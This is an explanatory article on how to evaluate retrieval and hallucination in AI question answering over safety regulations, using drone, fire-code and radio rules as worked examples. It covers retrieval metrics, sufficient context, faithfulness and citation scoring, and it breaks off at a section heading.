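# Evaluating hallucination and grounding in AI question answering over safety regulations

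## How these systems answer questions about regulations, and how they can be wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection for passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The collection, known as the corpus, might hold aviation rules, fire codes, drug-manufacturing guidance or a power plant's own procedures. A passage is a piece of a document, such as one article of a regulation, that the system indexes and retrieves as a unit. RAG appeals to regulated industries because general-purpose models are trained on little of the industries' specialised material, and because staff who act on an answer need to see the text it is based on.

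Several organisations have built such systems or similar ones. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2024) tests a prototype for Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian nuclear operator whose staff need answers from decades of operating experience. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a virtual assistant for US nuclear plants, in collaboration with industry bodies such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026). *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant for compliance teams at the drug maker Roche, who must match changing regulations against company policy. *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) presents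 a tool for independent assessors of railway software, who query a project's documents against the European standard EN 50716.

### One question, from search to cited answer

Suppose an operator asks a drone-safety assistant how high a small drone may fly beside a 300-foot radio tower. The US rule is in Part 107 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available in the eCFR's continuously updated online edition, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). Section 107.51(b) limits altitude to 400 feet above ground level, unless the drone flies within a 400-foot radius of a structure and no higher than 400 feet above the structure's top. Under this section, the drone may fly up to 700 feet above the ground while it stays within that radius of the tower.

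Before the system can answer questions, a program splits every document in the corpus into passages. If it splits them after a fixed number of words, the 400-foot limit can end up in one passage and its exception in the next. Yang and colleagues observe that simple splitting rules often separate related clauses. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), who run a service over roughly 73,000 Chinese administrative documents, instead split each document by its own articles (*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*).

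An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects receive vectors pointing in similar directions. The same model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the system compares it with each passage vector *d* by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value approaches 1 as the two directions coincide. Many systems add a keyword score, commonly one called BM25, which rises when a passage contains the question's own words and gives rare words more weight. Bolton and colleagues combine the two:

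score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × normalised keyword score

In an invented example, the American rule, section 107.51, has a similarity score of 0.80 and a keyword score of 0.60. The European rule on drone heights has scores of 0.84 and 0.20, with the lower keyword score because it uses metres and so shares fewer words with the question. Similarity alone would put the European rule first, but the combined scores are 0.75 for the American rule and 0.68 for the European one, so the right passage moves ahead. Bolton and colleagues give the ten highest-scoring passages to a reranker, a slower model that reorders them by relevance to the question, and keep only the best four.

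The system next places these passages and the question in a prompt. Anwar and colleagues told the model to answer "based only on the following context" and not to use external information. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, written for Korean rules on national research projects. This prompt also tells the model to look for exceptions and provisos whenever the question doesn't specify the asker's circumstances.

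Instructing the model to use only the supplied text is meant to stop it from answering from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Anwar and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, an early model, how long a CANDU nuclear plant can tolerate an interruption of Class III power. The textbook answer is up to 5 minutes. The model answered 5 minutes when the prompt included retrieved passages. Without them, it answered 72 hours and gave a plausible explanation about maintenance and repairs. However, a model can still use parametric knowledge despite the instruction. Bolton and colleagues warn that a model with further training in a specialty can favour this knowledge over the retrieved text.

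The last step is to produce the answer and its citations. In Wang and colleagues' service, each assertion has a marker that points to the supporting clause. A good answer to the tower question would give 700 feet, the condition about the 400-foot radius and a pointer to section 107.51(b). The model has to add the tower's height to the allowance to get 700, because that figure doesn't appear in the section. A poor answer would give 400 feet and cite the same section. That answer would be wrong for this tower, even though the citation is genuine and the cited passage contains the figure.

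### What makes regulations hard to answer from

The answer to the tower question depends on the exception introduced by the word "unless". Binding thresholds usually have exceptions, and the conditions for these differ between jurisdictions even where the main rules look alike. EASA's *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency, sets a height limit of 120 metres (about 394 feet), almost the same as the American one, and also has an exception for tall obstacles. According to *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020), a drone may fly up to 15 metres above an artificial obstacle taller than 105 metres if it is within 50 metres of the obstacle and the entity responsible for the obstacle has requested it. A 300-foot tower is only 91 metres tall, so the European exception does not apply and the limit stays at 394 feet, whereas the American rule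 allows 700.

The wording of a passage may not show which of these rules governs a particular flight. Wang and colleagues argue that much of the information needed to answer a regulatory question lies outside any single passage: whether the document is the version in force, which region it covers, and what class of person or institution it applies to. Two documents can have almost identical wording but differ on the point that determines the answer.

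They compared their own service, which filters documents by version and scope before the model writes an answer, with a hosted Google service without added filtering rules. On 200 questions, their service scored 97.7 out of 100 and the hosted one scored 88.1. The two also used different models and indexes, so the gap cannot be attributed to the filtering alone. Seven of the hosted service's answers were substantively wrong even though they cited 13 documents on average. One answer said that Shenzhen's Longhua District pays certain doctoral graduates an allowance of 80,000 yuan, but the source provision sets it at 200,000.

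Definitions are another difficulty. Section 107.36 prohibits small drones from carrying hazardous material, but the term is defined in 49 CFR 171.8, which is in a different title of the code. A corpus that holds only Part 107 therefore lacks a definition needed to apply this prohibition. Section 107.3 also says that the definitions in Part 107 control if they conflict with those in section 1.1 of the same chapter.

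Answers can also become wrong when regulations are amended. The consolidated text of the EU's drone regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (European Commission, 2019), lists six amending regulations, the first from May 2020. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has until 7 December 2026 to issue Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review as of 3 December. At present, section 107.37 requires a small drone to yield to all aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would, in certain circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones flying under the new rules. An answer that drones always give way could become wrong on the day the new rule takes effect, and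 a corpus that had not been updated would still support it.

Many corpora also mix binding rules with guidance. FAA guidance documents lack the force and effect of law unless a statute or regulation expressly authorises them or a contract incorporates them. The FAA publishes an advisory circular to promote compliance with Part 107, and because its purpose is to explain, the circular is likely to match an operator's question better than the regulation does. An answer can accurately reproduce a recommendation from such a document and still mislead the operator by presenting it as a legal duty.

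### Hallucination, truth and grounding

A hallucination is a statement that the sources contradict or do not support. This definition suits a system meant to answer from documents, but the word has other meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any content that the source did not support, even if true, and many later authors use it simply for fluent text that is factually wrong.

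Two surveys, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied text. This vocabulary is not settled. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which leaves unclear how to classify an answer when the ground truth and the source disagree.

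A tester has to check whether each statement about a regulation is true, whether the retrieved text supports it, and whether the regulation in force supports it, because the answers can easily differ. A statement is grounded when the retrieved text supports it, even if it is false.

A statement can be true but ungrounded. For example, an operator asks whether a small drone may deliver a can of gasoline, and the search returns only section 107.36. The system answers that it may not, because gasoline is a hazardous material. That is correct under US transport rules. But the retrieved passage does not mention gasoline or define hazardous material, so the model must have supplied the link from parametric knowledge. The link happens to be correct, but the operator cannot confirm that from the citation.

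Conversely, an answer can be grounded but wrong simply because the source document is out of date. Suppose the corpus still holds the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation over human beings* (2018), and an operator asks about flying a drone over bystanders in the open. The 2018 text prohibits this because the people below must be taking part in the operation or have shelter. The Federal Register's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) added a third exception to section 107.39, for operations that meet the requirements of one of four categories. A system that retrieves the old section will answer no, and the source will fully support that answer, even though the flight may be lawful under the current rule.

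Whether a rule is in force also depends on the date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built test questions from amended German statutes. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the law dropped the requirement for a signed letter on 1 January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The current statute would permit this, but the order was unlawful because the amendment took effect only in August 2017. A system should answer questions about past events from the text in force at the time, not the newest text, and anyone investigating an old accident will have many such questions.

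A statement about what the law requires is usually true if the regulation in force supports it and false if it does not. But a statement can be true without that support. For example, a 300-foot tower is 91 metres tall, but no drone regulation supports that fact. A supported statement can also be false. Section 107.51 supports the 400-foot limit, but Part 107 does not apply to operators who fly under certain federal exemptions, unless the exemption provides otherwise. Their limit could be different, so an answer fully supported by Part 107 could be false for them.

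Ungrounded statements either contradict the source or cannot be verified from it. Liu and colleagues give the usual terms, intrinsic hallucination for the first kind and extrinsic hallucination for the second. If the retrieved passage is section 107.51, an answer that puts the general limit at 500 feet contradicts it. An answer that tells the operator to obtain the tower owner's agreement first is unsupported, because the section contains no such condition, though some other rule or the owner's property rights might impose one. A reviewer can reject the first answer from the passage alone but has to look elsewhere to check the second.

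Not all studies count unsupported claims as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues propose counting an answer as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false according to the chosen reference, so a claim whose truth is unknown does not automatically count. An answer with two unverifiable statements and no false ones would pass under their definition but fail under one that counts unsupported claims. Published hallucination rates are therefore comparable only between studies that treat unsupported claims the same way.

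Each type of error needs its own test. Retrieval tests check whether the search found the text needed to answer the question. In grounding tests, a person or a model compares each claim in the answer with the retrieved text. Tests of consistency with the source compare the answer with the regulation itself, and an answer can fail by omitting a condition or misstating one. Tests of uncertainty signalling compare the confidence the system expresses with how often it is right. To test how the system handles missing evidence, evaluators withhold the necessary text and record whether the system abstains, meaning it says it cannot answer from the evidence it has, or answers anyway.

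## Retrieval: was the text needed for the answer found?

The usual retrieval test uses a set of questions and, for each question, a list of "gold passages" that contain the answer. A program runs each question through the search and records where the gold passages rank in the results. The test takes little compute because no language model has to write an answer, so developers can repeat it whenever they change the embedding model or the way they split the documents.

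### Hit rate, recall and reciprocal rank

Hit rate at *k* is the share of questions for which at least one gold passage appears among the first *k* results. Recall at *k* is the share of a question's gold passages that appear there, averaged over all questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one question as

recall at *k* = |*R*ₖ ∩ *R*\*| / |*R*\*|

where *R*ₖ is the set of the first *k* results and *R*\* is the set of gold passages. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the position of the first gold passage:

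MRR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

*N* is the number of questions, and rankᵢ is the position of the first gold passage for question *i*. A question scores 1 if its first gold passage is ranked first, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth.

Suppose a tester asks a drone-safety assistant three questions. Its corpus contains both Part 107 and the transport definitions in 49 CFR 171.8. The ranks in this example are invented.

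| Question | Gold passages | Ranks | Hit at 5 | Recall at 5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high may a drone fly beside a 300-foot tower? | 107.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What counts as hazardous material that a drone may not carry? | 107.36 and 171.8 | 2 and 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| May a drone fly over bystanders? | 107.39 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Average** | | | **0.67** | **0.50** | **0.54** |

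The question about hazardous material counts as a hit, although the search returned the prohibition and missed the definition the operator asked for. Recall accounts for the missing definition. Many studies also report nDCG at *k*, which gives each retrieved gold passage a weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1), adds up the weights and divides by the total for a perfect ranking. The hazardous-material question has an nDCG at 5 of 0.63/1.63, or 0.39.

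The cut-off *k* should match the number of passages given to the language model. The railway tool by Bolton and colleagues retrieves ten passages and keeps four, so recall at 10 would count passages that never reach the model. Text can also be lost when a program trims the passages to fit a length limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, where recall at 5 explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Adding a second measure, whether the answer was still in the text that reached the model, raised this to 25.7%. Trimming removed the answer for 27% of the questions with perfect retrieval.

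Even at the right cut-off, these scores only measure matches between the returned passages and the list of gold passages, not whether a reader could work out the answer from the results. If the list omits a necessary definition or exception, a search can return every gold passage without giving the reader enough to answer the question. A search can also return the answer in a passage that isn't on the list and get no credit for it. For example, the FAA's advisory circular on Part 107 might restate the 400-foot limit. If the list names only section 107.51, a search that returns the circular but not that section scores zero.

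*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) counts a passage as relevant if it entails any claim in the reference answer, so text that nobody marked in advance can still get credit. But because one claim is enough, a passage with the 400-foot limit would count as relevant to the tower question even if the exception for structures were in the next passage.

### A retrieval test on Korean fire regulations

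South Korean fire-safety law has four layers: acts, enforcement decrees, enforcement rules and technical standards. The acts state general principles and leave the numbers and installation details to the lower layers. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SearchFireSafety, to test whether a search can find an answer spread over these layers.

The researchers collected 131 statutes and regulations in the versions in force on 30 April 2025. The date matters because a reform in 2022 split the national fire code into two new codes, and commercial search engines often still rank the old code first. About 2% of the provisions contained tables or formulas that the official site shows as images. GPT-4o transcribed these, and the researchers corrected the transcriptions by hand. They then divided the texts by article, paragraph and item into 4,467 passages, put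 the title of the law at the head of each, and recorded the citations between passages.

The 876 questions came from a government petition portal, where officials of the National Fire Agency had answered them. Almost half ask about installation methods and technical standards. The officials cited the relevant provisions in their answers, but only as plain text. The researchers extracted these citations, used keyword search to find candidate passages for each, and checked every match themselves. Each question ended up with an average of 1.5 gold passages.

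In one question, a petitioner wants to know whether the "floor area" of a 1,015-square-metre second storey includes the open-air corridor along one side or stops at the inner wall. The answer helps to decide whether the storey is a "windowless floor", a classification that can require sprinklers and other costly equipment. A decree under the fire-fighting systems act defines a windowless floor as one whose qualifying openings total no more than 1/30 of the floor area, which is about 34 square metres for this storey if its floor area is 1,015 square metres. The fire decree takes its method for measuring floor area from Article 119 of the enforcement decree of the Building Act, which measures to the centrelines of walls, columns and similar partitions. The rule needed to answer the question is therefore in building law, although the petitioner's wording closely matches the fire decree.

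Chae and colleagues compared keyword search with two embedding models, Qwen3-Emb-0.6B and BGE-M3. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Search method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 20 | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 23.4 | 30.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 48.7 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 embeddings with citation links | 53.3 | 62.3 | 73.5 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 53.8 | 61.7 | 72.8 |
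| BGE-M3 embeddings with citation links | 54.7 | 62.9 | 74.6 |

Keyword search did badly because petitioners and statutes use different words. Merging its ranking with BGE-M3's lowered recall at 10 from 53.8% to 49.8%, so the common practice of combining the two methods does not always improve retrieval.

The method with citation links starts from the fifteen best results and raises the score of the passages that they cite. If *S* is a passage's similarity score and *B* is the bonus it receives from the passages citing it, the new score is

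*S* + 0.3 × *B* × (1 − *S*)

A passage with a similarity of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.5 would rise to 0.49. The bonus shrinks for passages that very many others cite, such as the opening article of an act. The factor (1 − *S*) gives larger increases to passages that the search had ranked low.

Following citations raised recall at 10 by 4.6 percentage points with the Qwen3 model and by 0.9 with BGE-M3, less than the floor-area question suggests. The gains were probably small because following citations works only when one of the top results directly cites a gold passage. This was uncommon, with a rate of 0.156, compared with 0.041 for links between passages that are merely similar. Training BGE-M3 on questions about fire law helped more, raising its recall at 10 to 57.3%.

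Retrieval can be even harder for other regulations. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested retrieval on 1,039 public enquiries that South Korea's finance ministry had answered. They excluded questions that named a law and searched 41,389 pieces of legislation. For more than half of the questions, the first 200 results included none of the provisions experts had cited. People described their situation in everyday language, while the statutes used technical terms.

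Chae and colleagues also measured how much imperfect retrieval costs in the final answer. GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer to 24.5% of the fire questions with no documents, 44.0% with the five best results from BGE-M3, and 59.0% with the gold passages. Better retrieval could therefore add up to about 15 points. The other failures, 41% of the questions, occurred with the gold passages already in the prompt. (GPT-4o also did the grading, and was somewhat stricter than human raters.)

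### Sufficient context

A different test is whether the retrieved text contains everything needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialised knowledge that the context lacks.

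A retrieved passage can be on the right subject and still lack the information needed to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave its name to the "page not found" error. A passage that explains what the error means and why it occurs is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory. In the Korean example, the fire decree alone is insufficient for the same reason, but it is sufficient together with Article 119, because the definition allows a reader to combine facts as long as the text supplies the connection.

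If a question has several readings, the context is sufficient only if it shows which reading applies and contains the answer for that reading. For example, a context with the American and European height limits is insufficient for the question "How high may I fly?" unless it also shows where the operator is.

The definition does not require the answer to be true, because Joren and colleagues wanted a label that a system could use while running, when it has no correct answer to compare with. The superseded 2018 text on flying over people therefore counts as sufficient context for a question about today's rule. A tester who uses the label for regulatory questions has to check separately that the passages are in force and apply to the person asking.

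The researchers label a context by giving a language model the question and the retrieved text, without a reference answer, and instructing it to output true or false. They checked the method against 115 examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the human label in 107 cases (93.0%). Checking only whether the text contained the known correct answer agreed in 80.9% of cases. All the examples came from general-knowledge benchmarks, so accuracy on legal text could differ.

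A version that needs less computation splits long contexts into chunks and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is. This is a poor fit for regulations. If the fire decree and Article 119 fall into different chunks, neither chunk is sufficient alone, so the whole context is wrongly labeled insufficient.

These labels show that a context can contain the gold passages and still be insufficient. MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts, supplies a fixed set of supporting texts with each question. Yet 55.4% of those contexts received the automatic label "insufficient", though some of these labels are surely wrong. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the search found the needed text. Joren and colleagues found that large models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, partly from parametric knowledge and partly by guessing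 between two options.

### When a search misses the gold passage but finds the answer

A test with gold passages seems to avoid the work of labelling every retrieved context, because a question can be treated as unanswerable from the results if they include none of the gold passages. This matters most for scoring refusals. The scorer needs to know whether the evidence was retrieved, because a system should answer if it was and abstain if it was not.

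Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations about subjects such as law, medicine and drones. They ran four search methods, whose nDCG at 10 ranged from 0.18 for the weakest to 0.59 for the strongest, and kept the first five documents from each. The language model phi-4 then labelled each set of five "yes", "partly" or "no" for whether it supported the core of the reference answer.

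The shortcut's precision is the share of "no gold" contexts that lack the answer, excluding the partial cases. With the weakest search, 375 such contexts lacked the answer and 173 contained it, a precision of 375/548, or 0.68. Precision fell to 0.44 and 0.18 with the next two methods and to 0.10 with the strongest.

One of their examples asks why glucose meters respond only to glucose and not to other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the search didn't return that document. Under the shortcut, the question is counted as having no answer in the results, even though the returned document answers it.

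The precision falls because a stronger search leaves fewer real failures. The number of contexts that phi-4 judged to lack the answer, whether or not they included the gold document, dropped from 386 to 42. When a stronger search misses the gold document, it is also more likely to have found the answer elsewhere. In 41% of these false misses for the second-strongest method, the answer was in a document that the benchmark had picked as a tempting wrong result for the same question. In another 19% it was in the gold document for a different question, in 14% in a near-copy of a gold document, and in 13% in another part of the same page.

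Phi-4 might label contexts sufficient merely because their documents are on the right subject, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked its labels in several ways. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 250 contexts without knowing which search had produced them, and by its labels precision fell from 0.70 to 0.21. A small model, Qwen3-4B, correctly answered 62–67% of the questions when given contexts that phi-4 had labelled sufficient even though they lacked the gold passages. With no documents, it correctly answered 1% of those same questions. With contexts that phi-4 had labelled insufficient, it correctly answered 23–30%. Precision fell less, from 0.72 to 0.50, on MTRAG, a benchmark whose gold passages were chosen by human annotators. The labellers often disagreed about individual contexts, so the downward trend is more certain than the exact figures.

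With the strongest search, 72% of the contexts without gold contained the answer. On those questions, the shortcut would give full marks to a system that refused and take points from one that answered correctly from the documents. The shortcut also made models look unable to tell sufficient contexts from insufficient ones. A common measure of this ability is the chance that a model rates a sufficient context as more answerable than an insufficient one, where 0.5 equals guessing. With the strongest search, all three models tested scored between 0.50 and 0.54 under the shortcut. Qwen3-4B scored 0.72 under phi-4's labels.

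Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels also changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of the 258 comparisons between systems that such a study might report. The researchers recommend labelling each retrieved context by its content, using judges from more than one model family.

Regulations are prone to this problem because guidance restates rules and lower-level rules repeat higher ones. The Korean fire officials had no reason to cite every provision that would support their answers, so some of the misses behind the 54% recall at 10 may be false. A system that abstained after such a miss would have abstained wrongly.

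### Does better retrieval give better answers?

Retrieval improved accuracy in a test on the Radio Regulations, the international treaty text that governs the use of radio frequencies. El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without retrieved passages. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 70.9%, and a smaller DeepSeek model's rose from 36% to 59%. GPT-4o scored only 59.6% when whole documents were put into its prompt without a search. In one case, the model had to state the limit on the signal strength that certain Earth-observation satellites may produce at the geostationary orbit. It answered −168 decibels (relative to one watt per square metre) from what it had learned in training, and −174, the correct figure, when given the regulation.

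Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, had a less encouraging result with 947 laws and policy documents about AI. They trained a search model called ColBERT on questions from this field. The best version raised MRR from 0.64 to 0.75 and recall at 5 from 0.22 to 0.29. But with the improved search, the accuracy of answers written by Mistral, a small language model, fell from 0.605 to 0.580. With a version of Mistral they had tuned to human preferences, accuracy fell from 0.601 to 0.559.

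El Kassimi and colleagues' radio study compared retrieval with no retrieval, whereas Mathur and colleagues' policy study mainly compared a trained search with an untrained one. Scores were higher with retrieval in both studies. In the policy study, Mistral scored 0.581 with no retrieval and 0.605 with the untrained search. The radio study provides no evidence that a better search leads to better answers. At one passage length, when the DeepSeek model read five passages instead of three, the retrieval score rose from 92% to 95% and answer accuracy went from 59% to 57%, a change within the margin of error.

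The questions help explain why retrieval added so much more in the radio study. A language model had generated each one from a passage in the corpus being searched, so the corpus always contained the answer. In the policy study, the 300 questions came from expert commentary, and some concerned documents that were not in the corpus. One asked about the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The search returned the acts for earlier years, and the model sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 provisions. Another asked about the public sector's role in South Korea. The search found documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model answered as if they described South Korea. Better search cannot retrieve a document that is missing from the corpus, and it may return other documents that seem more relevant and so make a wrong answer more convincing.

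The policy study's retrieval got worse by one measure after training. The language model reads the first 20 passages, and recall at 20 fell from 0.59 to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all the trained versions. Training had moved some relevant passages to the top but pushed others out of the first 20. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the researchers looked for gold passages only in the untrained search's first 50 results for each question. Anything that only a trained version could find therefore counted as irrelevant. The retrieval scores also came from a separate set of 50 synthetic questions, so they do not show how well the search performed on the 300 questions that produced the accuracy figures.

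The radio study's headline retrieval accuracy of 97% needs similar care. It is the share of questions for which the retrieved text shares enough words, in the same order, with the text used to make the question. At one passage length, the score rose from 0% with three passages to 91% with seven, which suggests that it depends heavily on the amount of text returned. The 97% is not comparable with the 54% recall for Korean fire law.

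The effect of retrieval is clearer in studies that vary the search model and the language model independently. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) pairs every search model it tests with every language model, and each of its questions has a supporting passage. It finds that retrieval quality is the main driver of performance and that failed retrieval causes most hallucinations. This fits the missing-documents explanation, since better search helps when the collection contains the needed text.

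Small tests can easily exaggerate the benefit of reranking. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026) reports that the average share of claims supported by the retrieved text rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when a reranker was added to a system for policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the paper's scores for the ten individual questions average 0.70 with the reranker. The two systems have the same average on nine of those questions, and the whole gain comes from the other one, on which the system without the reranker scored zero.

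Kim and Lee tested whether better retrieval scores went with better answers, question by question, in their finance enquiries. They used twelve combinations of search, reranker and language model. A higher nDCG at 20 went with fewer incorrect answers in eight of the twelve. Higher recall at 200 showed no such benefit, and in two combinations it went with fewer correct answers. Kim and Lee conclude that retrieving too much overwhelms the model, but their models received only the top 20 passages, so passages ranked 21 to 200 could not have had that effect. A simpler explanation is that recall at 200 mostly measures text the model never read.

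## Grounding: is each statement supported by the retrieved text?

A language model can receive the right passages and still misread them or add to them. Grounding tests look for these errors.

A person or an automatic judge (a model that labels answers in place of a human) first splits the answer into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own. The person or model then compares each claim with the retrieved text and labels it supported if it follows directly from the text, contradicted if it conflicts with the text, or unsupported if the text is not enough to decide. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) calls these labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

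Two rates summarise the labels. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, which usually means contradicted or unsupported. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, measure the share of claims that the retrieved text supports, which they call faithfulness:

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

*S* is the set of statements in the answer, and *V* is the set of those that the judge finds supported. In the first prompt, a model creates one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. In the second, it receives the retrieved text and the statements, and gives a short explanation and a yes or no for each statement. "No" covers both contradicted and unsupported statements, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The method needs no reference answer, so a tester can also run it on questions from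 real users.

Suppose the search for the earlier question about the 300-foot tower returns section 107.51, on altitude, as passage 1 and section 107.37, on giving way, as passage 2. The model's answer, invented for this example, has four sentences containing five claims.

| Sentence | Claim | Passages cited | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 400 feet of the tower, the drone may fly up to 400 feet above its top. | 1 | Supported |
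| 2 | The drone must give way to aeroplanes, helicopters and balloons. | 2 | Supported |
| 2 | The operator must obtain the tower owner's agreement. | 2 | Unsupported |
| 3 | Away from structures, the limit is 400 feet. | 1 and 2 | Supported |
| 4 | That limit is measured from sea level. | 1 | Contradicted |

The text supports three of the five claims, so faithfulness is 0.6. The claim-level hallucination rate is 40%, or 20% if the tester counts only contradictions. The answer as a whole counts as hallucinated either way.

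### Citation recall and citation precision

Faithfulness compares each claim with all the retrieved text, regardless of which passages the answer cites. A reader who follows a citation needs to know whether the cited passage supports the sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures for this, both of which treat each sentence as one statement.

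Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by the passages they cite. A sentence scores 1 if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citations.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- *c* alone does not entail *s*
- the other passages in *C* entail *s* without *c*

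A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

In the tower answer, sentences 1 and 3 each score 1 for citation recall. Sentence 2 scores 0 because passage 2 supports only half of it and does not mention the owner's agreement. Sentence 4 scores 0 because passage 1 contradicts it. The answer's citation recall is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

The answer has five citations. The citation in sentence 1 and the citation of passage 1 in sentence 3 both count. The citation of passage 2 in sentence 3 is irrelevant because passage 1 supports that sentence without it. The other two citations score 0 because the sentences they appear in score 0. Citation precision is therefore 2/5, or 0.4.

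*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) criticises both measures. Some sentences need no citation, so recall can be too low, and the precision rule can penalise an answer too heavily for extra citations. In a regulatory answer, a citation to the definitions section might help the reader but still count as irrelevant.

### How the choice of claims changes the score

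The faithfulness score of 0.6 depends on how the judge split the answer into claims. The same answer, with the same two errors, scores 0.5 if the judge treats each sentence as one claim, because the text supports two of the four. It scores 0.71 if the judge splits the list in sentence 2 into separate claims for aeroplanes, helicopters and balloons, because the text then supports five of seven.

Splitting an answer into statements can also count one mistake twice. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879. Their method produces one statement about Spain, one about Barcelona and one about the year, so the wrong birthplace makes two of the three statements unfaithful.

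A claim can also lose information that the judge needs. The 700-foot limit in a good answer depends on the tower's height, which appears only in the question, and the second prompt used by Es and colleagues doesn't include the question. Section 107.51 supports the statement "the drone may fly up to 700 feet beside a 300-foot tower". If the first prompt leaves out the tower and produces only "the drone may fly up to 700 feet", which the section doesn't support, the judge could mark a correct answer as unfaithful.

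Too little splitting can instead hide unsupported claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models often accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them. A judge that accepted sentence 2 of the tower answer because its first half is supported would miss the invented duty to obtain the owner's agreement, and the sentence-level score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

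Hu and colleagues tested different claim sizes on 2,100 answers that people had labelled. They compared seven automatic checkers by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three labels equal weight. Checking sentence by sentence scored 5 points higher than checking whole answers. Checking phrases within sentences scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped. Triplets of a subject, a relation and an object scored highest, 10 points above whole answers. These results came from general questions and summaries. The triplets' advantage may not hold for regulations, because a triplet has no obvious place for a condition such as "within 400 feet of the tower".

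Occasional mistakes in splitting seem to matter less than the choice of unit. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers with citations, reports a manual check of 120 text segments, 11 of which had problems such as a slight change of meaning or a pronoun without its noun. Correcting these changed scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments and only 0.006 across all 120. A tester comparing two systems should therefore use the same splitting method for both, even if it makes some mistakes.

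### Claim-level and answer-level rates in a legal test

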